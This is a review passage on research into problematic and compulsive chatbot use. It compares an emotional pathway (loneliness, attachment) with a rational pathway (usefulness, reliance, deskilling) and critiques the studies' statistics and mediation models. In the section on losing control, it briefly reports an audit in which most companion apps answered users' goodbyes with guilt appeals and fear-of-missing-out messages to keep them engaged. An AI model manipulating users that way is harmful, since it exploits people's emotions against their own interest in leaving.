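According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people become attached when they perceive a partner as safe and reliable, and a chatbot can seem both. However, Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports research in which users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that looked at people's interactions with ChatGPT for intimacy, passion and commitment, the three parts of love in a well-known psychological theory.

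Preferring a chatbot to people competes with human relationships in a way that attachment alone need not. The idea comes from Richard Davis's cognitive-behavioural model of pathological internet use (2001), which traces such use to unhelpful thoughts and behaviour in people already vulnerable because of problems such as loneliness. In Scott Caplan's 2010 extension of the model, some people prefer to socialise online because they feel safer and more confident there than face to face. This preference leads them to use the internet to regulate their moods, and both weaken self-control. Caplan calls the result deficient self-regulation, which combines obsessive thoughts about being online with compulsive use.

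Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026), in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, applied the model to 280 users of Replika and then to 274 users of Character.AI. They replaced the general preference for online contact with a "parasocial preference", a liking for one particular chatbot that grows out of good experiences with it and can lead a person to choose it over other relationships. Their results were similar for both apps:

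| Path | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial preference to mood regulation | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Parasocial preference to deficient self-regulation | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Mood regulation to deficient self-regulation | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Deficient self-regulation to pathological use | 0.60 | 0.77 |

In the third row, people who preferred the chatbot were more likely to use it to improve their mood, but surprisingly, this use had no significant link to weak self-control once preference was in the model. If this is right, seeking comfort from Replika is less of a warning sign than preferring it to people. The result also counts against the simplest version of the emotional pathway, in which relief itself produces compulsion. Suh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they did not measure preference, which might explain some of the association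 they found with emotional use.

The large coefficients in the table are probably not standardised. When one variable alone predicts another, the square of the standardised coefficient equals the share of variation explained. A standardised coefficient of 0.81 would explain about 66% of the variation in mood regulation among Character.AI users, but the paper reports 38.5%. The coefficients should therefore not be compared in size with those from other studies.

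The measure of preference is also doubtful. Fröbel and colleagues adapted it from research on airline brands, where preferring one airline means choosing it over its competitors. A person might strongly prefer Replika to other chatbots and still rather spend time with a friend.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether chatbots replace people, because their second survey asked how much time users spent with others in person. Users who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with people (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The indirect effect on wellbeing was only about −0.02. Because the researchers measured all three at the same time, people with few companions may also have turned to the app because they lacked company.

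### Losing control

In Fröbel and colleagues' study, participants with poor self-regulation reported more pathological use, and the link was stronger among lonelier participants. The coefficient for Replika was 0.64 among lonelier users and 0.43 among the rest, and for Character.AI it was 0.94 and 0.51. Less lonely people may have more to draw them away from the app when their self-control fails, such as a dinner invitation or a partner who complains.

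Deficient self-regulation already includes compulsive use, and questionnaires on pathological use usually include questions about failed attempts to cut down. A strong link between deficient self-regulation and pathological use is therefore close to a link between two descriptions of the same difficulty, and it does little to explain how a contented user becomes unable to stop.

Zhang and colleagues' data offer a more independent test. People who had used a chatbot mainly for companionship were no more likely to still be using it a year later (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference), though they should have been if companionship made it hard to give up. The odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use (odds ratio 1.95). Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108 had stopped using the app, so leaving was fairly common. Zhang and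 colleagues did not ask whether anyone had tried to leave and failed, so those still using the app may simply have liked it.

Other apps besides Character.AI also make leaving harder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or fear of missing out. These messages increased engagement in a general sample, so even someone who isn't lonely or attached can stay longer than they meant to.

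### Does the distress come first?

Most of the associations along the pathway could also run in the opposite direction. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may lose touch with friends, become nervous around other people and think less of themselves. Researchers need to measure the same people at least twice to separate the two directions.

*AI technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early attempt to test whether distress and dependence predict each other over time. It followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose measured dependence rose over a semester. The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones. This let them test whether distressed teenagers became more dependent than classmates who started out equally dependent but not distressed. They could also test whether dependent teenagers became more distressed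 than classmates who started out equally distressed but not dependent.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* reports that escape and social motives explained part of this effect. The compensatory account predicts this one-way pattern. Research on internet addiction, by contrast, has found that distress and addiction each predict the other.

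A semester may be too short for dependence to damage a teenager's mental health, and the teenagers who dropped out of the study may have been the ones it harmed. With only two surveys, the model also cannot fully separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. If some teenagers are always more anxious and more dependent than their classmates, anxiety can appear to lead to dependence, or dependence to anxiety. The same review describes longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

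Among adults, whether loneliness precedes or follows social use of chatbots depends on how researchers measure loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

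Both could be true if chatbot use affects passing feelings of isolation more than a person's lasting sense of having people around them. The answer to a single question is also more easily affected by a bad day. In PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Their outcome was loneliness rather than compulsive use.

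Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between engagement with Character.AI at the start and wellbeing a year later. Wellbeing was lower only among people who were still heavily engaged, and the indirect effects were small, at −0.02 to −0.03. Unhappy people may have been the ones who stayed heavily engaged. The least happy users and the less intensive users were more likely to answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover what the 63% who did not answer would have reported.

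For adolescents, there is reasonable evidence that distress can lead to dependence, but none yet that dependence worsens distress. For adults, there is some evidence for both. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot can test more directly whether dependence worsens distress.

### Heavy use without loneliness

Many heavy users of companion chatbots are not lonely. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users, mostly in the United States, for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025). Curiosity about the technology and entertainment were the most common reasons for starting, and only about 12% mentioned companionship. Longer sessions did not directly predict loneliness (β = 0.060, p = 0.126), and the number of sessions was unrelated to it. Neuroticism (β = 0.358) and a small social network (β = −0.316 for network size) were much stronger predictors.

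This result does not fully rule out harm from chatbots, because the analysis also controlled for problematic use. Problematic use was itself associated with loneliness (β = 0.166), and people with longer sessions reported more problematic use. Session length therefore had a small indirect effect on loneliness through problematic use (0.018). Long sessions may contribute to loneliness only in people who develop problematic use, but lonely people may equally have been more likely to develop it.

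Some users described getting real support from chatbots. One went to an AI companion when lonely because it felt safe and would not judge them. The largest group in the survey, 23% of users, had low loneliness and strong social networks, and many of them talked to a chatbot about emotional matters. Liu, Shih and colleagues also cite a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. So for some lonely people, a chatbot may be meeting the need that is considered a risk in the emotional pathway.

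Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes statistically sorted the participants into seven groups, two of which had the highest scores for problematic use. "Lonely moderate users", about 14% of the sample, had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to people. "Fulfilled dependent users", about 18%, had the longest sessions but were less lonely than average, and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. The groups overlapped so much that many participants could have been placed in a different one, so they are best read as rough descriptions.

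The fulfilled users may be developing a problem, or they may not have one at all. Their scores came from an adapted version of Caplan's questionnaire, and his model counts preferring online contact and using the internet to improve one's mood as symptoms. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot and feels better afterwards can therefore score fairly high without ever having tried and failed to stop.

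## The rational pathway: from usefulness to reliance to compulsive use

The rational pathway starts with a task instead of an unmet need, and its first steps are sensible. Suppose a junior analyst takes two hours to write a weekly report, and a chatbot drafts it in ten minutes. She uses it again the next week, and her manager gets used to the speed and asks for more, so she starts using it for summaries and emails too. After a few months with little writing practice, she is less confident in her writing. Writing a report herself would still take two hours, but that now seems unbearably long, so she opens the chatbot before thinking about what she wants to say.

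Dagnino and colleagues consider the existing research compatible with a cycle in which people adopt AI to perform better, come to expect good results from it, and lose some of the abilities they wanted it to improve. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps. The evidence is weakest for the pathway's last step, from relying on a chatbot to being unable to stop using it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons why unaided work might start to feel worse. When a chatbot finishes tasks in seconds, people may change their idea of how long a task should take, so the same work seems to take more effort than before. Each task they hand over would then make the next more tempting to hand over. People who seldom work without a chatbot also have few chances to find out what they can do, so they may underestimate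 themselves and give up sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either directly.

### Where cognitive offloading stops being adaptive

Cognitive offloading is much older than chatbots, and a shopping list is a simple example. Offloading can free attention for something more important, but whether it does harm depends on the task.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking a chatbot how to approach a problem, which leaves the person to solve it, from asking for the complete answer, which removes the practice of solving it.

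Offloading therefore stops being adaptive when a person hands over work they need to practise, accepts results unchecked where errors would matter, or keeps delegating when it takes more effort than it saves. Hailey did the last of these when she asked for another revision of an email that was already good enough. Offloading is compulsive only if the person tries to work unaided and keeps going back to the chatbot.

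People can pass the first of these points without noticing, because a fluent explanation feels like understanding. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. The students scored higher during practice but lower on a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people likewise performed better with AI than they later did alone.

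Maier and colleagues' own experiment, with 704 people practising fractions, suggests that this lack of awareness contributes to over-delegation. Some participants received feedback on how much help they had requested and what it meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). The researchers found no evidence that offering more points for using less help changed either outcome. If feedback is enough to change what people do, they were probably delegating out of convenience rather than compulsion.

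### When the chatbot is taken away

The best recent evidence on what people lose comes from three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues (1,222 participants). The researchers gave one group a GPT-5 assistant for a series of problems, then removed it for the last three. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. The control group worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

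The table gives the results for the last three problems, which both groups did unaided:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments. In each, about half of the gap came from skipping more problems and the rest from giving more wrong answers, so people both gave up more often and did worse when they tried. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

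The large gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass that test without knowing how to do fractions, so more weak participants may have remained in their group. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap was six percentage points instead of 17. That is a small effect, though it followed a session of only about 15 minutes.

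Later performance seemed to depend on how people had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

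Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study does not show whether the effect lasted minutes or much longer. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Someone who skips a fraction problem in an online study may still work hard at a problem that matters to them.

Evidence from longer use is harder to interpret. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after months of working with AI, detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without it than they had before they started using it. These doctors may have lost some of a skill they already had, whereas a student who copies answers may never acquire it. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over those months may explain the decline. In the logic-puzzle study, people who had asked for AI help later solved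 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 among those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, however, and those who struggled may have been more likely to do so.

Skill loss and compulsive use can occur separately. A person who has forgotten how to do fractions may feel no urge to open ChatGPT, and a programmer who codes well alone may be unable to stop prompting. Liu and colleagues' experiments could not show whether participants would have struggled to stop using AI, because the researchers took it away. Lost skill could still make compulsive use more likely by making it harder to cut down. An analyst who now writes slowly and badly on her own has more to lose by giving up the chatbot than she did when she started using it. An abstention trial, in which people go without a chatbot for a time, would test that link better than a fractions test.

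### From relief to avoidance

Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, looked for a series of steps linking need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, to problematic use. They expected people low in this trait to find AI especially pleasant, start using it to avoid difficult work, and eventually lose control of their use.

They surveyed 452 students at a Chinese university who used generative AI for their studies at least once a week. At the start of a semester, the students answered questions about their need for cognition and how good it felt to use AI for academic work. Four weeks later, they reported how much they used AI to avoid difficult tasks, how stressed they were, how well they could judge AI output, and how problematic their use was. The seven items on problematic use covered loss of control and preoccupation, such as finding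 it hard to stop using AI when they should be focusing on something else.

| Link | β |
|---|---|
| Need for cognition to positive feelings about AI | −0.41 |
| Positive feelings to avoidance motivation | 0.45 |
| Avoidance motivation to problematic use | 0.30 |
| Positive feelings directly to problematic use | 0.25 |

In Kong and colleagues' study, students who got less enjoyment from thinking felt better about using AI. Those who felt better about it were more inclined to use it for avoidance, which in turn was associated with problematic use. Multiplying the coefficients for these three links gives an indirect effect of about −0.055. The shorter route, which goes from positive feelings straight to problematic use, has an indirect effect of about −0.10, nearly twice as strong, although Kong and colleagues emphasise avoidance.

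This supposedly cognitive chain includes positive feelings, which are measured with a scale that has an item about the "relief and satisfaction" of solving a difficult assignment with AI. In the emotional pathway, a chatbot relieves loneliness or anxiety, and here it relieves the strain of thinking. The two pathways may therefore differ more in what people want relief from than in how relief leads them to use the chatbot again. This interpretation also fits I-PACE, the framework Kong and colleagues used.

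The last step, from avoidance motivation to problematic use, was stronger among students with high academic stress (a coefficient of 0.45) than among those with low stress (0.15). This makes sense, because a student who dislikes hard work can still do it when there is plenty of time, but may see no alternative to the chatbot when facing three deadlines.

AI literacy had the opposite association. Kong and colleagues measured it by how well students thought they could evaluate AI output and use it ethically. The coefficient for avoidance was 0.42 among students with low literacy and 0.18 among those with high literacy. The link was weaker with high literacy, but the data do not show that it disappeared, so Kong and colleagues' conclusion that high literacy "neutralized dependency risks" is too strong. The coefficient of 0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), while a smaller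 coefficient of 0.15, for students with low stress, was significant (p = 0.035).

The two surveys also provide limited evidence about the order of events. Students reported their need for cognition and feelings about AI in the first survey, and their avoidance, stress, literacy and problematic use in the second, four weeks later. The first survey did not measure avoidance or problematic use, so it is unknown whether either increased. A student who had already lost control in the first week would look the same in the results as one who lost it in the fourth. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the measures of avoidance and problematic use may also overlap, since both concern AI use.

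### Why other surveys find no link with need for cognition

Two studies found little evidence that disliking mental effort leads to dependence on language models. Both used LLM-D12, which has separate subscales for relying on a model for tasks and for company. In Spain, Tran and colleagues found almost no association between need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mental effort, and either task dependence (β = −0.039) or dependence for company (β = −0.028). In Turkey, Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found no significant association between need for cognition and the two subscales taken together (p = 0.102).

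Unreliable measurement may have hidden a link in Turkey, where the short questionnaire on need for cognition had a reliability of only 0.62 (researchers usually want at least 0.70). Unreliable measurement cannot explain the Spanish result, because the same questionnaire's reliability was 0.87 there.

A more likely explanation is that the studies looked at different outcomes. LLM-D12 measures whether people turn to a model for decisions and feel less confident without it, whereas Kong and colleagues asked about loss of control. Someone who loves hard problems may rely on Claude every day to work on more of them. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues interpret their result this way, as a sign that people offload strategically rather than to avoid thinking. They may be right, but the survey did not record why people delegated. If some delegated to avoid thinking and others to do more of it, the two groups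 would cancel each other out and the result would look the same.

The samples differed too. If people who enjoy effort are less likely to become regular users, the Spanish and Turkish studies would have missed this, because they mostly left out occasional users. Kong and colleagues included students who used AI as little as once a week. These students were also answering about coursework, where a chatbot lets them avoid hard thinking.

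The method of analysis may also have contributed, because Tran and colleagues' estimates adjust for other variables, including how favourably people viewed AI. If a low need for cognition leads to dependence by making AI more appealing, as Kong and colleagues propose, adjusting for that appeal would remove part of the association. Researchers could settle much of this by giving both sets of questions to the same people, including occasional users, and reporting the results with and without these adjustments.

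Answers to individual LLM-D12 items suggest that even regular users more often enjoy a model's help than feel uneasy without it. On the six-point scale, the item about feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with the model averaged about 3 in both countries, the highest of the six items on task dependence. The item about unease when making decisions without it averaged about 2. This fits the idea that unease develops late and only in some people, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

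### Stress, expectations and trust

Academic stress gives students a reason to hand AI work that they would otherwise want to do. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that linked negative feelings about studying to over-reliance through performance expectations, the belief that AI will improve one's results. It traced those feelings to neuroticism, impulsivity and self-critical perfectionism. A perfectionist who enjoys writing may still delegate an essay because her own draft never seems good enough.

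The evidence on expectations is mixed, since another study in the review did not find that they predicted over-reliance. Two studies found that students with more confidence in their academic abilities relied on AI more. One confused this confidence with a belief that AI is effective, but the other measured it properly. This finding conflicts with the simple account that people rely on AI because they doubt themselves. Confident students may delegate more readily because they trust themselves to spot mistakes. Alternatively, confidence may fall only after long reliance, as it did with Hailey, and a single survey would miss the change.

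Trust was the strongest predictor of task dependence in Tran and colleagues' survey (β = 0.28), slightly ahead of internet addiction (β = 0.25). People predictably hand decisions to a system they consider reliable, and this is often reasonable if the system is in fact reliable. The association with internet addiction is more worrying because it suggests that some people who depend on a model for tasks have trouble controlling their time online in general.

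AI literacy seems to protect people in some studies and put them at risk in others. Kong and colleagues found that students with higher AI literacy reported less problematic use, but Dagnino and colleagues describe a study of mathematics teachers in which higher AI literacy was associated with more reliance on AI. Dagnino and colleagues suggest that competence and familiarity may encourage people to delegate too much.

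These findings conflict less than they appear to, because reliance can be harmless and literacy can mean different things. A teacher who knows how to get good worksheets from a chatbot has good reason to use it often. Kong and colleagues removed questions about operating the technology and kept those about judging its output. Skill with the tool may therefore increase use, while critical judgement may help people limit it. This remains a hypothesis. Kong and colleagues relied on students' ratings of themselves, and students who control their use well may simply conclude from this that they have good judgement. Knowing the risks also doesn't guarantee control, because people can understand how a habit harms them and still keep it up.

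### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Most of these studies start with a researcher's definition of dependence. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) instead asked 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, to define AI dependence in their own words. The participants, recruited in the summer of 2025, used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. They also said whether they or someone they knew was dependent on AI, and answered items from existing questionnaires on dependence and problematic use.

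Of the 290 participants, 74 agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week, and they were more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. They also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to make life easier and to improve their abilities. Only five gave reasons related to companionship, so this group is closer to the rational pathway than most people in studies of attachment. Feelings still played a part, as dependent participants were more likely to say that a chatbot's validation increased their use, and less likely to reject outright the idea that they used one to manage their feelings.

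Their accounts match many steps of the pathway. Several said they were getting better grades by handing schoolwork to a chatbot, which gave them a reason to continue. A programmer who now mostly reviewed chatbot-written code felt their own coding skills weakening and felt pressure to work faster. Some participants turned to AI before thinking about a problem, although they knew it would be better to try first. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", despite knowing that they could learn without it. Nobody tested the participants' skills, so these are only perceptions of lost ability, but a person who feels incapable may stop trying even if the feeling is wrong.

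The items that failed to separate the two groups are at least as informative:

- how long a typical session lasted
- difficulty controlling use
- failed attempts to cut down
- lost sleep
- damaged relationships

Apart from session length, these are among the clearest signs of problematic use, and the median answer to each was the lowest possible in both groups. So at least half of the people who called themselves dependent firmly denied having tried and failed to cut down. Even for the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", their median answer was disagreement.

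However, Milton and colleagues counted an item as separating the groups only if the difference was both large and statistically significant. Across all participants, feeling dependent still correlated with difficulty controlling use (0.34) and failed attempts to cut down (0.27). A minority of the dependent group may therefore have had real trouble stopping, which the medians would not show.

Milton and colleagues conclude that existing questionnaires miss what dependence is like for young people, and that new ones should cover frequent use, delegation and lost confidence. Those experiences deserve study, especially in people still learning a profession. But the mismatch may also mean that young adults use "dependent" in its everyday sense, for something they rely on and would not like to lose. The study's questionnaire may have encouraged this, since it included the example of people being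 "dependent" on glasses to see. A scale built on that meaning would mostly identify people who rely on chatbots but can stop using them.

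## Testing both pathways in one model

Surveys of loneliness and attachment often don't measure how useful people find the chatbot, and surveys about coursework often leave out fondness for it. The same person may be attached to a chatbot and rely on it for work, so a study that measures only attachment can attribute to it an association with compulsive use that is due to reliance. A dual-path model estimates both pathways from the same people's answers, so researchers can compare them.

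### How to build a dual-path model

Researchers begin by choosing the variables. A simple model has two predictors (loneliness and perceived usefulness), two mediators (attachment and reliance) and one outcome (compulsive use). A mediator is an intermediate variable that may connect a predictor to the outcome. The model consists of three equations:

attachment = a₁ × loneliness + a₂ × usefulness + error

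reliance = a₃ × loneliness + a₄ × usefulness + error

compulsive use = b₁ × attachment + b₂ × reliance + c₁ × loneliness + c₂ × usefulness + error

The coefficient b₁ describes how compulsive use differs between people who differ in attachment but are alike in reliance, loneliness and usefulness. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are direct paths, which bypass both mediators. Each route's indirect effect is again the product of its coefficients, as in this invented example:

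| Route to compulsive use | Coefficients | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, through attachment | 0.40 × 0.35 | 0.140 |
| Usefulness, through reliance | 0.50 × 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Usefulness, through attachment | 0.15 × 0.35 | 0.053 |
| Loneliness, through reliance | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.005 |

The first two rows show the emotional and rational pathways. The third row connects them, because people who find the chatbot useful also become somewhat attached to it. Half of the indirect association between usefulness and compulsive use runs through this attachment, and the other half runs through reliance.

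Two mediators may also share causes that the model leaves out. For example, impulsive people might become both more attached and more reliant. Researchers can allow for this by letting the unexplained parts of the mediators correlate. *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, a study of first-year university students, did this for worries about privacy and unreliable output. It also checked whether the model needed direct paths from the predictors to the outcome.

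The next step is to find out how precise each indirect effect is, usually by bootstrapping. From a sample of 500 people, a computer draws 500 at random, replacing each person after the draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It estimates the whole model again on this new sample, then repeats both steps perhaps 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form a confidence interval. Bootstrapping suits indirect effects because each is the product of two uncertain numbers, and such products often have a lopsided distribution, which simpler formulas don't account for.

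Checking whether one pathway is stronger than the other takes a separate test. Suppose the interval for the emotional pathway runs from 0.08 to 0.20 and the interval for the rational pathway from −0.01 to 0.11. Only the first excludes zero, but this doesn't show that the emotional pathway is stronger, since both true values could be 0.10. Researchers have to subtract one indirect effect from the other in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for the difference excludes zero.

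Models with many routes also produce chance findings. If a team tests 20 independent routes that don't exist, each at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. *How AI Companionship Develops* guards against this with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows.

### Emotional against functional attachment

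*When AI Becomes a Friend* (Huang, Shi and Pei, 2026) uses the terms "emotional" and "rational" for two mechanisms of problematic chatbot use. It appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in March. Its entry in the bibliographic database Researchr has no abstract, and the title alone does not show which mechanism is stronger.

*Exploring the effect of attachment on technology addiction to generative AI chatbots* (Huang and Huang, 2025), the survey of 364 users that Vasiliu cites, made a similar comparison earlier in the same journal. People who found a chatbot humanlike and empathetic tended to be more emotionally attached to it. Those who rated the system and its information highly tended to have more functional attachment, a bond based on how well the chatbot works. Of the two, only emotional attachment was associated with technology addiction.

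This favours the emotional pathway, but a missing association is weaker evidence than it may seem. A survey of 364 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.15, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Vasiliu also doesn't report testing the difference between the two kinds of attachment. Functional attachment also differs from the reliance that troubled Hailey, who had lost confidence in writing without ChatGPT. A person can value a well-made tool and still work happily without it.

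Research on motives gives similar results. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* found that escape and social motives were the strongest predictors of AI dependence in all four machine-learning models tested. Vasiliu reports that in the two-wave study of Chinese adolescents, escape and social motives connected distress with later dependence, but practical and entertainment motives did not. However, that result concerns only the route that begins with distress. Anxiety gives a teenager no particular reason to want more help with chemistry, so practical motives could fail to explain the effect of anxiety and still lead to dependence in other teenagers.

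Other studies give usefulness a larger role. In *Dual Drivers of Emotional and Efficiency Needs* (2025), Mingzhen Liu proposed a "demand-behavior" dual-path model in which emotional and efficiency needs both drive dependence. Liu surveyed only 64 people, asking whether AI chat tools could be their "emotional sustenance", whether the tools improved their work or study, and how dependent they thought they were. The coefficient was 0.293 for efficiency and 0.201 for emotional needs, from which Liu concluded that efficiency had the leading role, with an influence about 46% greater.

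The data do not support that conclusion. The two coefficients differ by 0.092, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 for that difference. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one is less than two-thirds of its standard error. The sample also gave little chance to observe the emotional pathway because, judging by the published percentages, only two of the 64 people used chatbots mainly for companionship.

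Despite its name, Liu's model is an ordinary regression with two predictors and no mediators, so it cannot show how either need leads to dependence. One result relevant to the rational pathway is that people who thought chatbots made them more efficient also reported more unease when they could not use one (correlation of 0.352).

*Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning* reports a survey of students at three institutions in Changde, China, that included mediators. Students who found generative AI more useful were more dependent on it. Procrastination accounted for about 19% of this association, and metacognitive self-regulation, which is how well students plan and check their own learning, accounted for 13%. A path from self-regulation to procrastination accounted for another 4%. The remaining 64% was direct, meaning the mediators did not explain it. Some of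 it may be harmless, since students have good reason to depend on a tool that helps them.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Liu asked people how dependent they thought they were, and some may have taken this to mean ordinary reliance, as the young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues seem to have done. The study of Chinese adolescents also measured "dependence", but with items adapted from symptoms of smartphone addiction. A fair comparison would have to use failed attempts to stop as the outcome for both pathways.

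### What the links multiply to

*Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness* (2026) is useful practice in reading these models, although its outcome is loneliness, so it does not test either pathway to problematic use. In December 2024, the researchers surveyed 516 adults in China who actively used chatbots. They proposed two chains from chatbot use to loneliness. One runs through perceived misinformation, meaning how often people think a chatbot has misled them, and the other through trust. Both then pass through "negative emotions".

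Chatbot use predicted trust (0.383) more strongly than it predicted perceived misinformation (0.318). Yet the abstract gives the trust pathway as the weaker one, at 0.023 against 0.062. If those two figures described the whole chains, the links after the first would have to multiply to:

misinformation: 0.062 ÷ 0.318 = 0.195

trust: 0.023 ÷ 0.383 = 0.060

The published links multiply to much less:

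misinformation: 0.333 × 0.188 = 0.063

trust: 0.124 × 0.188 = 0.023

Apart from rounding, these are the figures in the abstract. The abstract therefore gives only the later part of each chain, from misinformation or trust onwards, and omits the step from chatbot use. With that step included, the chains are far weaker:

| Chain | Use to mediator | Mediator to negative emotions | Negative emotions to loneliness | Whole chain |
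|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.318 | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.020 |
| Trust | 0.383 | 0.124 | 0.188 | 0.009 |

The trust chain's first link is about 20% stronger than the misinformation chain's, but its second link is little more than a third as strong. The last link is the same in both chains, so it doesn't affect the comparison. As the abstract states, the whole chains did not differ significantly (the interval for the difference was −0.001 to 0.027).

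The paper reports a significant difference between the later parts, with an interval of 0.032 to 0.045. That interval is only 0.013 wide, which is too narrow to be right. The intervals for the two parts are 0.063 and 0.031 wide, so the interval for their difference should be at least about 0.032 wide, even if the two estimates always rose and fell together. The difference may still be real, but the paper overstates how precisely it is known.

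The effects through both chains are small. The simple correlation between chatbot use and loneliness was 0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The paper nevertheless reports a significant total effect of 0.029. That figure is only the sum of the effects through the two chains, because the main model had no direct path from use to loneliness. The model explained 3.5% of the variation in loneliness.

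People who trusted chatbots more were less lonely (a correlation of −0.190), whereas the trust chain implies that they should be slightly lonelier. The main model could not show this negative association because it allowed trust to affect loneliness only through negative emotions. Adding a direct path from trust to loneliness and recalculating from the published correlations gives that path a coefficient of about −0.24. Trust and negative emotions together would then explain about 9% of the variation in loneliness.

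The variable names can also mislead. The trust items cover whether the chatbot's information is reliable, so the "emotional-trust pathway" includes nothing about affection or comfort. The items for negative emotions cover dislike of chatbots replacing human skills and worry that heavy use will weaken a person's thinking, so a cheerful teacher with doubts about AI would score high. Chatbot "use" means how long people had been using Chinese and foreign chatbots over the previous year, which is a poor measure of how intensively they used them.

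### Several models can fit the same answers

The direction of the arrows in a dual-path model comes from the researchers. With a single survey, the data often cannot show whether they chose correctly. Suppose that loneliness correlates at 0.40 with attachment, and attachment at 0.50 with compulsive use. There are at least three simple explanations:

- Loneliness leads to attachment, which leads to compulsive use.
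- Compulsive use leads to attachment, which leads to loneliness.
- Attachment leads to both loneliness and compulsive use.

If there are no other links, each of the three explanations predicts a correlation of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 between loneliness and compulsive use. If the survey finds 0.20, all three fit perfectly. Testing fit can rule out models that predict a different correlation, but it cannot distinguish among these three.

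Researchers put the same variables in different orders. In the study of Chinese adolescents, distress leads to escape and social motives, which lead to dependence on AI. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* proposes that dependence makes students more inclined to use AI as an escape, which makes them less creative. Both orders are believable. A student may start using a chatbot to avoid her problems, or she may start using it for essays and later find that it also takes her mind off them.

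Measuring everything by self-report adds another difficulty, because some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. If loneliness, attachment and compulsive use were unrelated, but this tendency accounted for a fifth of the variation in each score, the three scores would correlate at 0.20. A mediation model would then estimate the link from loneliness to attachment at 0.20 and the link from attachment to compulsive use at about 0.17, giving an indirect effect of about 0.03. In a sample of 500, this spurious effect would usually be statistically significant.

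The researchers who surveyed the 516 adults tested for this problem by checking whether a single factor explained more than half of the variation in all the answers. It explained 26%, but a bias as large as the one in the example could also pass this test. The researchers acknowledged that the test is limited and that they could not rule out the problem.

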